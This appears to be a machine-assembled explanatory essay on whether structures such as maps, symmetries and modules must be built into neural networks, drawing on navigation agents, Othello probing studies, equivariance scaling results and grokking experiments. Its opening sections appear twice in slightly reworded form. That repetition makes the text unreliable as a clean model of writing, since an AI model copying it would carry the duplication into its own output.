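# Is a structure necessary or only sufficient? Building it into a neural network versus training without it

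## What it means for a structure to be necessary or sufficient

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data or by trial and error. Researchers often explain what a trained network can do by pointing to a structure, such as a map for finding the way, small local filters for recognising images, or a parse tree (a diagram of how the words of a sentence group together) for language. If an engineer builds the structure in and the network does well, the structure can evidently help, but the network may not have needed it. To find out, researchers have to train a network without building the structure in, check whether it still does the task, and look inside to see whether the structure has formed anyway.

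Robot navigation illustrates the difference. Engineers have long given mobile robots explicit maps, usually through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the robot builds a map of an unfamiliar place while working out where it is on that map. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives SLAM a central role in perception and navigation. But roboticists have argued for years about whether robots need it, and the survey *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) discusses that question near its start.

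*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent (a program that acts in an environment) to navigate simulated houses without a map module. The agent was a network of generic parts, with a depth camera and a sensor that gave its exact position. In houses it had never seen, it missed its goal about once in a thousand attempts, and its paths were nearly as short as possible. So a map doesn't have to be built in, at least for this task. The agent's success alone doesn't show whether the network had made a map of its own.

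### The terms

A structure is an organised way of computing or representing something. It is *built in*, or hard-coded, when a designer put it there through the architecture, the training target, or the loss (the error score that training reduces). It is *emergent* when researchers find it in a trained network although neither the design nor the training directly specified it. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for maps and reserves the word "explicit" for designed ones, and omitting that word causes a lot of confusion.

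An *inductive bias* is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. A built-in map is one source among many. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tried to remove any bias towards mapping. They gave their agents no map-like component, no training signal about maps and no side tasks, only a reward for approaching and reaching the goal. But even a generic network has inductive biases. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes this point about language, noting that architectures trained on the same data may generalise differently, so each has its own biases. Since every learner has some bias, leaving a structure out tests whether that structure is necessary, not whether a learner could manage with no bias at all.

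Researchers use two main tools to look inside a trained network. A *probe* is a second model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. An *ablation* removes or silences part of the network to see how its behaviour changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each can support. An accurate probe shows that the information can be read from that activity, which is a correlation. An ablation shows that interfering with that part changes behaviour under the conditions tested. This is a causal finding, but it doesn't prove that the part is *the* mechanism.

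### One counterexample is enough

"Structure S is necessary for task T" is a claim about every system that does T, including systems nobody has built yet. Write T(x) for "system x does the task" and S(x) for "system x has the structure". The claim is then

$$\text{for every system } x: \quad T(x) \rightarrow S(x)$$

The claim that a structure is necessary for a task is false if even one system does the task without it. Systems that do the task and have the structure are consistent with the claim, but no number of them proves it, because the next system may be an exception. This is the ordinary logical sense of "necessary". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) gives the standard definitions: x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x.

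Partsey and colleagues grant that there are many good reasons to develop mapping technology, but say nobody knows whether navigation needs it. (One of them is Dhruv Batra, a computer scientist then at Georgia Tech and Meta, who also co-wrote both of the navigation papers led by Wijmans.) They propose building a navigator without a map. If it works, explicit mapping is not necessary. They call this a way to "refute the contrapositive". The contrapositive of "whatever navigates has a map" is "whatever has no map cannot navigate". The two are logically equivalent, so a mapless navigator disproves both. "Counterexample" is a plainer and stricter name for it. Their own agent reached 94% of its goals in a noisy simulation, which they present cautiously as more evidence that mapless navigation is possible. I think the argument is logically sound, and the only reason for caution is that 94% may not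 count as doing the task.

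## What it means for a structure to be necessary or sufficient

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which training sets from data or by trial and error. Researchers often explain what a trained network can do by pointing to a structure, such as a map for finding the way, small local filters for recognising images, or a parse tree (a diagram of how the words of a sentence group together) for language. If an engineer builds the structure in and the network does well, the structure can evidently help, but the network might have done well without it. To find out, someone has to train a network without building the structure in, check whether it still does the task, and then look inside to see whether the structure has formed anyway.

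Robot navigation illustrates the difference. Engineers have long given mobile robots explicit maps, usually through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the robot builds a map of an unfamiliar place while working out its position on it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives SLAM a central role in perception and navigation. But roboticists have argued for years about whether robots need it, and the survey *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) discusses this question near its start.

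Then agents (programs that act in an environment) learned to navigate without a map module. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a network of generic parts in simulated houses, with a depth camera and a sensor that gave its exact position. In houses it had never seen, it missed its goal about once in a thousand attempts, and its paths were nearly as short as possible. So a built-in map is not necessary, at least for this task. The network's success alone does not show whether it learned a map of its own.

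### The terms

A structure is an organised way of computing or representing something. It is *built in*, or hard-coded, when a designer puts it there through the architecture, the training target, or the loss (the error score that training reduces). It is *emergent* when researchers find it in a trained network although neither the design nor the training specified it directly. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for maps and uses "explicit" only for the designed kind, and a lot of confusion comes from leaving that word out.

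An *inductive bias* is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. A built-in map is one of many sources of such bias. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) took care to remove any bias towards mapping. Their agents had no map-like component, no training signal about maps and no side tasks, only a reward for approaching and reaching the goal. But even a generic network has biases. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that architectures that learn from the same language data may generalise in different ways, so each has its own biases. Leaving a structure out therefore tests whether that structure is necessary, not whether a learner could succeed without any bias.

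Researchers study the inside of a trained network with two main tools. A *probe* is a second model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. An *ablation* removes or silences part of the network to see how its behaviour changes. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an accurate probe shows that the information can be read from the activity, which is a correlation. An ablation shows that interfering with that part of the network changes behaviour under the tested conditions, which is a causal finding but doesn't prove that the part is *the* mechanism.

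### One counterexample is enough

"Structure S is necessary for task T" is a claim about every system that does T, including systems nobody has built yet. Write T(x) for "system x does the task" and S(x) for "system x has the structure". The claim is then

$$\text{for every system } x: \quad T(x) \rightarrow S(x)$$

The claim that a structure is necessary for a task is false if even one system does the task without it. Systems that do the task and have the structure are consistent with the claim, but no number of them proves it, because another system that does the task may lack the structure. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) gives the ordinary logical definitions, in which x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x.

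Partsey and colleagues grant that there are many good reasons to develop mapping technology, but say nobody knows whether navigation needs it. (One of them, Dhruv Batra, also co-wrote both of the navigation papers led by Wijmans.) They propose building a navigator without a map. If it works, explicit mapping is not necessary. They call this a way to "refute the contrapositive". The contrapositive of "whatever navigates has a map" is "whatever has no map cannot navigate". The two sentences are logically equivalent, so a mapless navigator disproves both, and "counterexample" is a plainer and stricter name for it. Their own agent reached 94% of its goals in a noisy simulation, which they present cautiously as more evidence that mapless navigation is possible. It is debatable whether 94% counts as doing the task, but the argument is valid either way.

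The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics uses the same reasoning. It holds that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from it alone, so they must start with some knowledge of grammar. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) collects passages in which researchers use neural networks to test this argument. If the argument is right, a learner with no prior knowledge of syntax cannot judge sentences as well as people do, so a network that does so without such knowledge limits the argument's scope.

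Finding the same structure in many systems does not show that it is necessary. In *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory*, a 2023 Georgia Tech news release, Erik Wijmans reasons from convergent evolution, the separate appearance of the same trait in unrelated species. He says that mammals, insects and now AI agents all build maps, so "perhaps mapping is the natural solution to navigation". He is right to say "perhaps", because his own paper acknowledges a controversy over whether ants and bees form maps. Even a natural solution may not be the only one. The paper's example of convergence is the eye, which vertebrates and jellyfish evolved separately, but the paper also discusses blind mole rats, which find their way without sight.

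All of this assumes a fixed task, but researchers do not always fix one. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in only one house, it memorised the shortest paths and reached every goal there, but reached none in a new house. Navigating a known house and navigating an unfamiliar one are different tasks, so a counterexample for one does not apply to the other. Partial success also makes necessity hard to judge. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) describes networks that learned to form English yes/no questions without any explicit bias towards sentence structure. They did better than one would expect if that bias were absolutely necessary, but perhaps not well enough to show that it is unnecessary.

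### Sufficient, given the rest of the system

A classical robot with a map still needs some way to locate itself, plan a route and drive its wheels. So "a map is sufficient for navigation" means that, with the rest of the system R held fixed, adding the map S enables the robot to navigate.

$$R(x) \land S(x) \rightarrow T(x)$$

The same map may be useless with a worse R. A claim of this kind can also be true but uninformative. For example, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of small working parts inside language models, points out that a whole model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

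The rest of the system matters just as much when the structure is missing, because it may supply what the structure would have supplied. The agent in *DD-PPO* received its exact position at every step. A robot without such a sensor might need a map to track its position, and need that position to navigate. Partsey and colleagues found the direct link between mapping and navigation weak, but they allow that an indirect link, through localisation over long periods, may still be strong.

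Showing that one structure is sufficient can also be evidence that another is unnecessary. In *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024), agents that follow visual routes find a hidden goal in an open-field task that researchers often assume requires a cognitive map, meaning an internal model of the layout. If those agents contain nothing that counts as a map, then a map is not necessary for that task. Building them without a map module is not enough to establish this, because an agent could still learn a map.

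### Necessary to build in, or necessary to have

A structure is *necessary to build in* if no system can solve the task unless a designer supplies it. It is *necessary to have* if every system that solves the task contains it, whether by design or by learning. The first claim is stronger because it implies the second, provided training does not remove the structure. A system that succeeds without containing the structure refutes both claims, while one that succeeds by learning the structure refutes only the first. For example, the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues refute only the first claim for maps, because they had no map module but learned to keep map-like information in memory.

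An engineer deciding whether to spend a year on a map module wants to know whether the map has to be built in. Someone who studies how brains or networks work cares more about whether the system has to have a map at all, even a learned one. The review *Going Places* (2025) describes biologists and roboticists approaching this issue with little exchange between them. Biologists have long disputed how much explicit spatial information the brain stores, and roboticists now have learned systems that rely much less on maps made in advance.

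In a weaker and more practical sense, a learner may also "need" a structure to learn with a given amount of data or compute. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this sense from the others. Large language models show that a statistical learner can acquire rules of syntax without innate grammar, but they typically train on orders of magnitude more language than a child receives. Their success refutes the claim that grammar must always be built in, but does not settle whether a learner given only as much language as a child would need it.

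### What a leave-out test can show

In a leave-out test, researchers train a system without building in the structure and check whether it still solves the task. If they then search the trained system for the structure, they can distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Necessary to build in? | Necessary to have? | What may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system fails | Still open | Still open | Too little training, poor tuning, an unsuitable architecture |
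| It solves the task, and nobody finds the structure | No, for this task | No, if the search was good enough | A weak probe, or a probe for the wrong variable |
| It solves the task, and the structure is there | No, for this task | Still open, with one more agreeing case | The network may not use the structure |

Failure to learn a task without a structure is the least informative result, because the cause may be too little training. *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019) compared classical map-and-plan systems with learned ones, and the classical systems won among agents with depth cameras and position sensors. *DD-PPO*, by Wijmans and colleagues, points out that the learned agents in that comparison had only 5 million steps of experience. At 75 million steps the ranking reversed, and at 2.5 billion, 500 times the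 original amount, the learned agent came within 3% of a planner that could see the true map. The early failure was due to insufficient training, so it did not show that navigation needs a map.

If a network without the structure fails at a single budget, this supports only the claim that the structure is needed at that budget, and only if the same network succeeds when the structure is added and nothing else is changed. Repeated failure across many sizes and budgets, with performance levelling off, is better evidence that the structure is necessary, but it is not proof.

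A probe can miss a structure that is present. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only weigh and add up the activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random, untrained weights. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. With linear probes alone, the natural conclusion would have been that the network plays legally without representing the board.

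Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. The network had represented the board linearly all along, but the earlier linear probes had used labels that didn't match that representation. Similarly, the sighted navigation agents in which Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a map may still have one, in a form that nobody has tried to read.

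A network can carry information that it does not use, so finding a structure in it does not show that it relies on that structure. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer Othello network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from it. Its choice of move did not depend on that board, whereas a four-layer network's choice did. The one-layer network meets the definition of having the structure, but it is weak evidence that legal play requires it. Finding the structure in more networks does not solve this problem by itself, though it makes the finding look less like an accident of one architecture. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the search to seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence of a learned board.

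Ablation can distinguish a structure that a network uses from one it doesn't use, though less reliably when the network has a backup. But it introduces another meaning of "necessary". In *Bigram Subnetworks*, a part is necessary if removing it from the trained model removes the behaviour. This applies only to that trained model, since a network that lacked the part from the start might have learned to do the job differently.

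### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory trains ten networks on a task without a module that everyone thought essential. Nine solve the task, and a probe then detects the structure in seven of those nine.

The module does not need to be built in. One network succeeding without it would have been enough to show this, and the other eight successes mainly show that the first was not a fluke. The tenth network's failure is not evidence that the module is necessary, because the other nine succeeded without it. An unlucky random start more likely caused the failure.

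Whether the structure is necessary to have depends on the two networks in which the probe found nothing. If either of them actually lacks the structure, the claim is false, whatever the other seven contain. The laboratory should therefore focus on those two, using stronger probes, checking other layers and other ways of encoding the same information, and running behavioural tests that only a system with the structure could pass. Reporting that the structure is "78% necessary" would be a mistake, because necessity has no degrees and seven out of nine measures only how often this recipe produces the structure (or how often this probe detects it).

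If a better probe finds the structure in all nine, the claim has survived a serious attempt to refute it but is still unproved. Even if 28% of the successful networks from this recipe lacked the structure, nine in a row would all have it about one time in twenty. That calculation also covers only this architecture and training method, while the claim covers every system that could do the task. The laboratory would also have to ablate the structure in each network, in case some contain it without using it.

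The module might still be worth keeping. If networks with it solve the task after a tenth of the training that networks without it need, then it is necessary when training is that short. This may be the only kind of necessity that matters to a laboratory that cannot run the full training.

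## Building the structure in: what hard-coded designs show

Convolution for images, Slot Attention for picking out the objects in a scene, and tree-structured language models are all hard-coded designs. If such a design solves a task, its structure is sufficient, given the rest of the system. Researchers who also train a matching system without the structure may find that the structure lowers the error, or lets the system reach the same error with less data or computing power. Neither result shows how the system without the structure would perform with more data or computing power, which is what the long argument over hard-coding is mostly about.

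### The case for and the case against

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it did no such thing. He treats cognition as a function of four inputs:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

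Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. DeepMind's programmers instead built in tree search (a method of exploring moves and replies), convolutional layers, the board and the rules. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, but dropped this for chess, where the symmetry doesn't hold.

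DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had none of this except the convolution. Marcus assumes that it could not have matched AlphaGo Zero at Go, and infers that the extra structure explains part of AlphaGo Zero's strength. This is plausible, but nobody had published the comparison. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried it, failed and did not report it. Even a published failure would have settled little, for the same reason that the early failures of learned navigators did. He concedes that this is the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

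He has a better argument that doesn't depend on necessity. A baby ibex on a cliff could in principle learn to walk by trial and error, but the errors would kill it, so it can be sensible to build in something that learning could have supplied. He also warns against generalising from a minimal design that works, because machinery that suffices for Go, chess and shogi may not suffice even for other games. His list of ten candidates for building in includes objects, causality and translational invariance (treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears). Yann LeCun, best known for his work on convolution, told him in a 2017 debate that none of the ten needed to be innate.

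*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) uses the history of the field to argue against building structure in. Sutton sees the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know, which always helps in the short term, but then progress levels off and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes their designs. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they judge designs by how well they work with the computation available now, even though computation gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. He says designers should leave the system to discover things such as space, objects and symmetries for itself.

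Some of this disagreement is about words. Marcus counts tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counts search and learning as the two general methods that work best in the long run, so both can cite Go as support. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Both accept that built-in structure can help, but they disagree about whether the help lasts as computation grows, which researchers can measure for one structure at a time. The best measurements so far are for symmetry.

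### Equivariance

The usual way to build a symmetry into a network is to make the network equivariant, which means that transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, give the general definition. A network f is equivariant to a group of transformations G if, for every g in G and every input x,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

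Suppose a network has to predict where a ball will be in one second. The ball is at (2, 0) and moves with velocity (0, 1), so the right answer is (2, 1). Now rotate the whole scene a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The ball is now at (0, 2) with velocity (−1, 0), and the right answer is (−1, 2), which is the old answer after the same quarter turn. An equivariant network that gets the first case right must also get the second right, along with the cases at every angle in between. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that rotating the scene rotates the answer. Engineers can help it with data augmentation, which means training it on randomly rotated copies of the data.

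### Does the advantage last?

Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated collisions of three to ten rigid objects. Given the objects' surfaces at two moments, a network had to predict them at a third. They compared a standard transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind most language models, with a transformer that was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections but otherwise as similar as they could make it. The designers had built both networks to ignore the order in which the surface pieces arrived and to move each object as a rigid whole, so the study measures what one symmetry adds to an already structured system.

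The first experiment fixed the computing budget and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network did better than the ordinary one, and its lead grew as the number of examples fell. But augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary network made thousands of passes over a small dataset. Limited data alone is therefore little reason to build the symmetry in.

The second experiment gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the training computation from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. At every level of computation, the equivariant network had roughly half the ordinary transformer's error. According to the fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The practical advantage may be much smaller, because the study counts idealised operations. Two models with the same count could differ by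 as much as a factor of ten in real training time, with the equivariant code making poorer use of the hardware.

The lead stayed roughly constant over the tested range. The two fitted curves would meet near 10^27 operations, but their slopes are statistically indistinguishable, so I wouldn't treat the crossing point as meaningful.

A 2025 study of molecules found a lead that grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, using 34 million training examples. They compared an unconstrained network with three that respect rotation in increasingly elaborate ways, ending with one called eSEN. In studies like these, error falls roughly as a power of the training computation C:

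$$L \propto C^{-\gamma}$$

A larger γ means that error falls faster as computation increases. It was 0.14 for the unconstrained network and 0.40 for eSEN. At those rates, halving the error takes about 130 times the computation for the unconstrained network and under 6 times for eSEN. The equivariant networks also scaled better when measured in actual hours on identical hardware, so their advantage doesn't depend on idealised counts of computation, at least for this task.

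To see why the two studies disagree, one has to split γ into its parts. Both model the error as a sum of two terms, one that shrinks with the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers) and one that shrinks with the amount of training data D:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training cost is proportional to N times D. Splitting a fixed budget between them in the best way gives

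$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha \beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

| Task and network | α (parameters) | β (data) | γ (computation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, ordinary transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Collisions, equivariant transformer | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Molecules, unconstrained network | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Equivariance raised β in both studies, so the network learned more from each extra example. It also raised α in the molecule study, but lowered it in the collision study, where the two changes nearly cancelled. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their α may be low because their equivariant network can represent free flight and gravity with very few parameters, but needs about as much capacity as an ordinary network to detect collisions precisely, which it must do to reduce the error further. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say only that the tasks are not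 directly comparable.

A good part of the constrained networks' advantage on molecules probably comes from their more detailed geometric features rather than from the symmetry constraint itself. The simplest of the three constrained networks had an exponent of 0.17, barely above the unconstrained network's 0.14. The large gains came from representing geometry in more detail, among networks that all respect rotation. Even within eSEN, allowing more detailed geometric features improved the exponent.

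Encouraging the symmetry through training did not have the same effect as building it in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a loss term that penalised the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies of each molecule, and γ did not change. They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. The unconstrained network overfitted without augmentation. Augmentation restored its earlier exponent of 0.14, but eSEN's advantage kept growing. Augmentation seems to substitute for fresh data, which also fits the collision study, but it didn't make the network scale like eSEN.

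The unconstrained network in that study may also have been a weak baseline. The researchers had avoided plain transformers because training became unstable as they scaled them up. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports on a plain transformer with a billion parameters, trained with the same amount of computation as a six-million-parameter eSEN. With no geometry built in, it reached competitive accuracy on energies and forces. It also learned to respect rotation approximately, scoring above 0.99 on a similarity measure. This comparison doesn't refute the scaling result, because a single compute budget can't show how fast accuracy improves with more computation. It does show that a network can reach that level of accuracy without built-in equivariance.

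Approximate symmetry may not be enough for every purpose. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), ordinary networks trained on the full range of rotations performed the task as well as networks with the symmetry built in, but never became exactly equivariant. When the training data covered only some of the rotations, they performed worse on the task too, even with 313 times the parameters and 16 times the data. The case for building the symmetry in is much stronger when a network must handle every orientation than when it must handle only orientations like those in training.

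Hard-coding a symmetry has drawbacks as well. In *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) proved for small two-layer networks that the constraint can reduce what a network of a given size can compute, though a larger network makes up for this loss. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, adds that exactly equivariant networks often need careful tuning and can be hard to train at scale. It rejects blanket rules for or against hard-coding, which seems right to me.

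If Sutton is right, the advantage of a built-in symmetry should eventually fade. It held steady in one study and grew in the other, so neither supports him. But neither study was large enough to test his claim, which is about the long run. The collision study stopped at 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used, and the molecule study was also at academic scale.

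### Separate modules that do not specialise

A built-in structure can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Engineers often divide a network into modules, hoping each will specialize in a different task. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether dividing the wiring this way leads the modules to specialize.

Their network had two modules, each densely wired inside, with a fraction p of the possible connections between them. In the basic set-up each module saw its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. This task suits specialists. Each module can recognise its own digit and tell the other module only whether that digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit. The researchers measured how separate the wiring was with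 a standard score, which for two equal modules is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as those connections disappear.

They then measured specialisation in three ways. They trained probes to read each digit from each module, silenced one module at a time to see which digit the network could no longer identify, and checked how similar a module's activity stayed when only one digit changed. Each method gives a score from 0, where neither module favours a digit, to 1, where each module handles only its own digit.

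All three scores stayed low even at Q above 0.4, which researchers would normally call very modular. Q is about 0.41 when only a tenth of the possible cross-connections are present, so fairly few connections were enough to keep the modules from specializing clearly. In an earlier version with larger modules, Béna and Goodman (2021) found in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that two of their three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections present.

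Specialisation did appear under some conditions. The two digits had to vary independently, because when one digit predicts the other, training puts less pressure on each module to ignore the other module's digit. When both modules received both digits, they divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both alone. Specialisation was stronger when each module had its own input, and when the network had a narrow bottleneck before the output or a single shared output. It also changed from moment to moment, and with many cross-connections it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate.

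These are tiny networks on a toy task, and the scores can miss some kinds of specialisation. Béna and Goodman note that one module sometimes made all the decisions while the other supplied context, which is arguably a division of labour. Still, separate wiring alone did not produce specialists, even on a task that was close to ideal for them. So even if a robot with a module labelled "map" finds its way, its designers still have to check that the module works as a map.

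Changing a network's training may work better than changing its wiring for producing specialised groups of neurons. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's connections into clusters lowered accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training made the groups specialise and kept accuracy close to the original.

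### Building in what a network has already learned

A designer can look inside a network that has already solved the task, find the structure there, and build it into the next network, rather than guess which structure will help. Yildirim (2026) tried this in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, on a problem where learning is unusually slow. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network gets every training example right early on but does badly on new examples for a long time, then quite suddenly gets those right too.

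The main task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Earlier research had shown that networks that master it place the numbers around circles and add them as angles, using sine and cosine waves (Fourier features). Because an angle has a direction but no length, Yildirim rescaled the network's internal vectors to length one at every step, so that only their direction could carry information. He bounded the output in a similar way. The constraint removes a freedom that the circular solution doesn't need and that he suspected the network was using to memorise, but it doesn't build in the circles themselves.

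An ordinary network took 54,160 passes through the training data on average to generalise, and the constrained one took about 2,400. At a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step), the ordinary network needed only 7,800, against 1,560 or 820 for the constrained one, depending on another training setting. The constraint therefore made learning between 5 and 23 times faster, and much of the ordinary network's original delay came from the low learning rate. Multiplication modulo 113 is a cleaner comparison because the ordinary networks there also had the bounded output, and the constraint still made learning about 13 times faster.

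The constrained networks still used the Fourier solution. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in a trained network's output, the network retained over 99% accuracy on addition. Building in some of the waves from the start reduced the number of passes only from 2,400 to about 2,100, so most of the gain came from the constraints.

He then tried the same constraint on a task with a different structure. The network is given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects (the group S5) and has to work out which reordering results from doing one and then the other. The order matters, unlike in addition, and earlier studies of successful networks had found solutions that do not reduce to simple circles. Ordinary networks generalised in 8 of 10 runs, after roughly 40,000 passes. The constrained networks failed in all 10 runs under each of two training settings. They learned the training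 examples perfectly but stayed near chance on new ones for the full 100,000 passes.

This failure makes the positive result more convincing, because a constraint that simply made training smoother should have helped on both tasks. But the failure doesn't prove that learning S5 is impossible under the constraint, since longer training or different settings might still work. Yildirim says at one point that he is not claiming a fundamental incompatibility.

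His second intervention is harder to interpret. Transformers normally learn how much attention to pay to each part of the input, but he fixed these weights to be equal. With this change, ordinary networks learned modular addition without the delay in all 10 runs. He says this is because equal weights make the network blind to order, which suits addition. But ordinary networks with equal weights also reached over 99% on S5, where a network blind to order would get many answers wrong because it would give the same answer to both orders of every pair. Information about order must have reached the output some other way, so his explanation is incomplete at best.

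The ordinary networks solved modular addition in every run and learned the circles by themselves, so the constraint wasn't necessary. It sped up learning on tasks whose solution was already known. Yildirim doubts that any single geometric constraint would do the same for something as varied as language. He discusses nGPT, a language model that also keeps its internal vectors at length one and trains 4 to 20 times faster than a standard transformer, but nGPT has adjustable scaling factors that can partly relax the constraint where it doesn't fit.

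## Leaving the map out: navigation agents

Researchers have tested leaving out the map mostly on a task called PointGoal navigation. The agent starts in a building it has never seen and receives the position of a goal relative to its starting point, for example five metres north and two metres west. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 or 36 centimetres of the goal, depending on the version of the task. The coordinates give the straight-line direction to the goal but not the location of the walls in between, so the task seems to require a map.

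An agent could succeed by wandering through every room first, so researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL). Each attempt gets the score

$$s \cdot \frac{d}{\max(d, w)}$$

and SPL is the average of these scores. Here s is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, d is the length of the shortest possible path, and w is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at goals 10 metres away. It walks 10 metres to one goal, walks 20 metres to another and never finds the last. Its success rate is 67%, and its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50%.

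### Leaving out the map but not the localisation

The agent in *DD-PPO* worked under easy conditions, with a perfect camera, exact movements and a sensor that gave its true position. Partsey and colleagues tested whether a mapless agent could cope without these advantages. Their simulation added noise to the camera images and movements, based on measurements from a real low-cost robot. It also removed the position sensor and stopped agents from sliding along walls. Earlier, when other researchers first tried the methods from the easy version under such conditions, their agents reached only about 5% of goals.

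To find out which difficulty was responsible, Partsey and colleagues restored the position sensor and kept the noise. A mapless agent with the same design as the one in *DD-PPO* then reached 99.8% of its goals, with an SPL of 80%. Even a planner with the true map had an SPL of only 84%, because the noise repeatedly pushes the robot off the shortest path. The noise was therefore a minor problem, and the agent's main difficulty was working out where it was.

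They then trained a separate network for visual odometry, the estimation of one's own movement from camera images. The network takes two successive images and the action between them, and estimates how far the robot moved and turned. Adding up these estimates gives the robot's position, and so the direction and distance of the goal. In the validation buildings, a basic version of the odometry network gave 64% success. More informative inputs, mirrored copies of the images, a larger network and ten times as much data raised this to 96%. On the public benchmark, the full system raised the best published success rate from 71% to 94%, and SPL from 53% to 74%. A trainable version of SLAM, which does build a map, had 65% success on the same leaderboard. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this gap is little evidence about the effect of maps themselves.

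This is good evidence against the agent needing a map module, but the system still has a lot of built-in structure for localisation, the other half of SLAM. The designers decided that the agent should track its position and separated that job from choosing actions. They trained the odometry network on up to five million pairs of images labelled with the true movement, and they hand-coded the arithmetic that turns movements into a position.

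Localisation was also the fragile part. In a different collection of buildings, the system's success rate fell from 96% to 79%, while that of an agent with perfect localisation fell only from 99.8% to 94%. On a physical robot, the system succeeded in one of nine attempts. It got 92% of the way to the goal but mainly failed to stop close enough. Nine attempts are too few to settle anything, but the 94% clearly describes performance in simulation.

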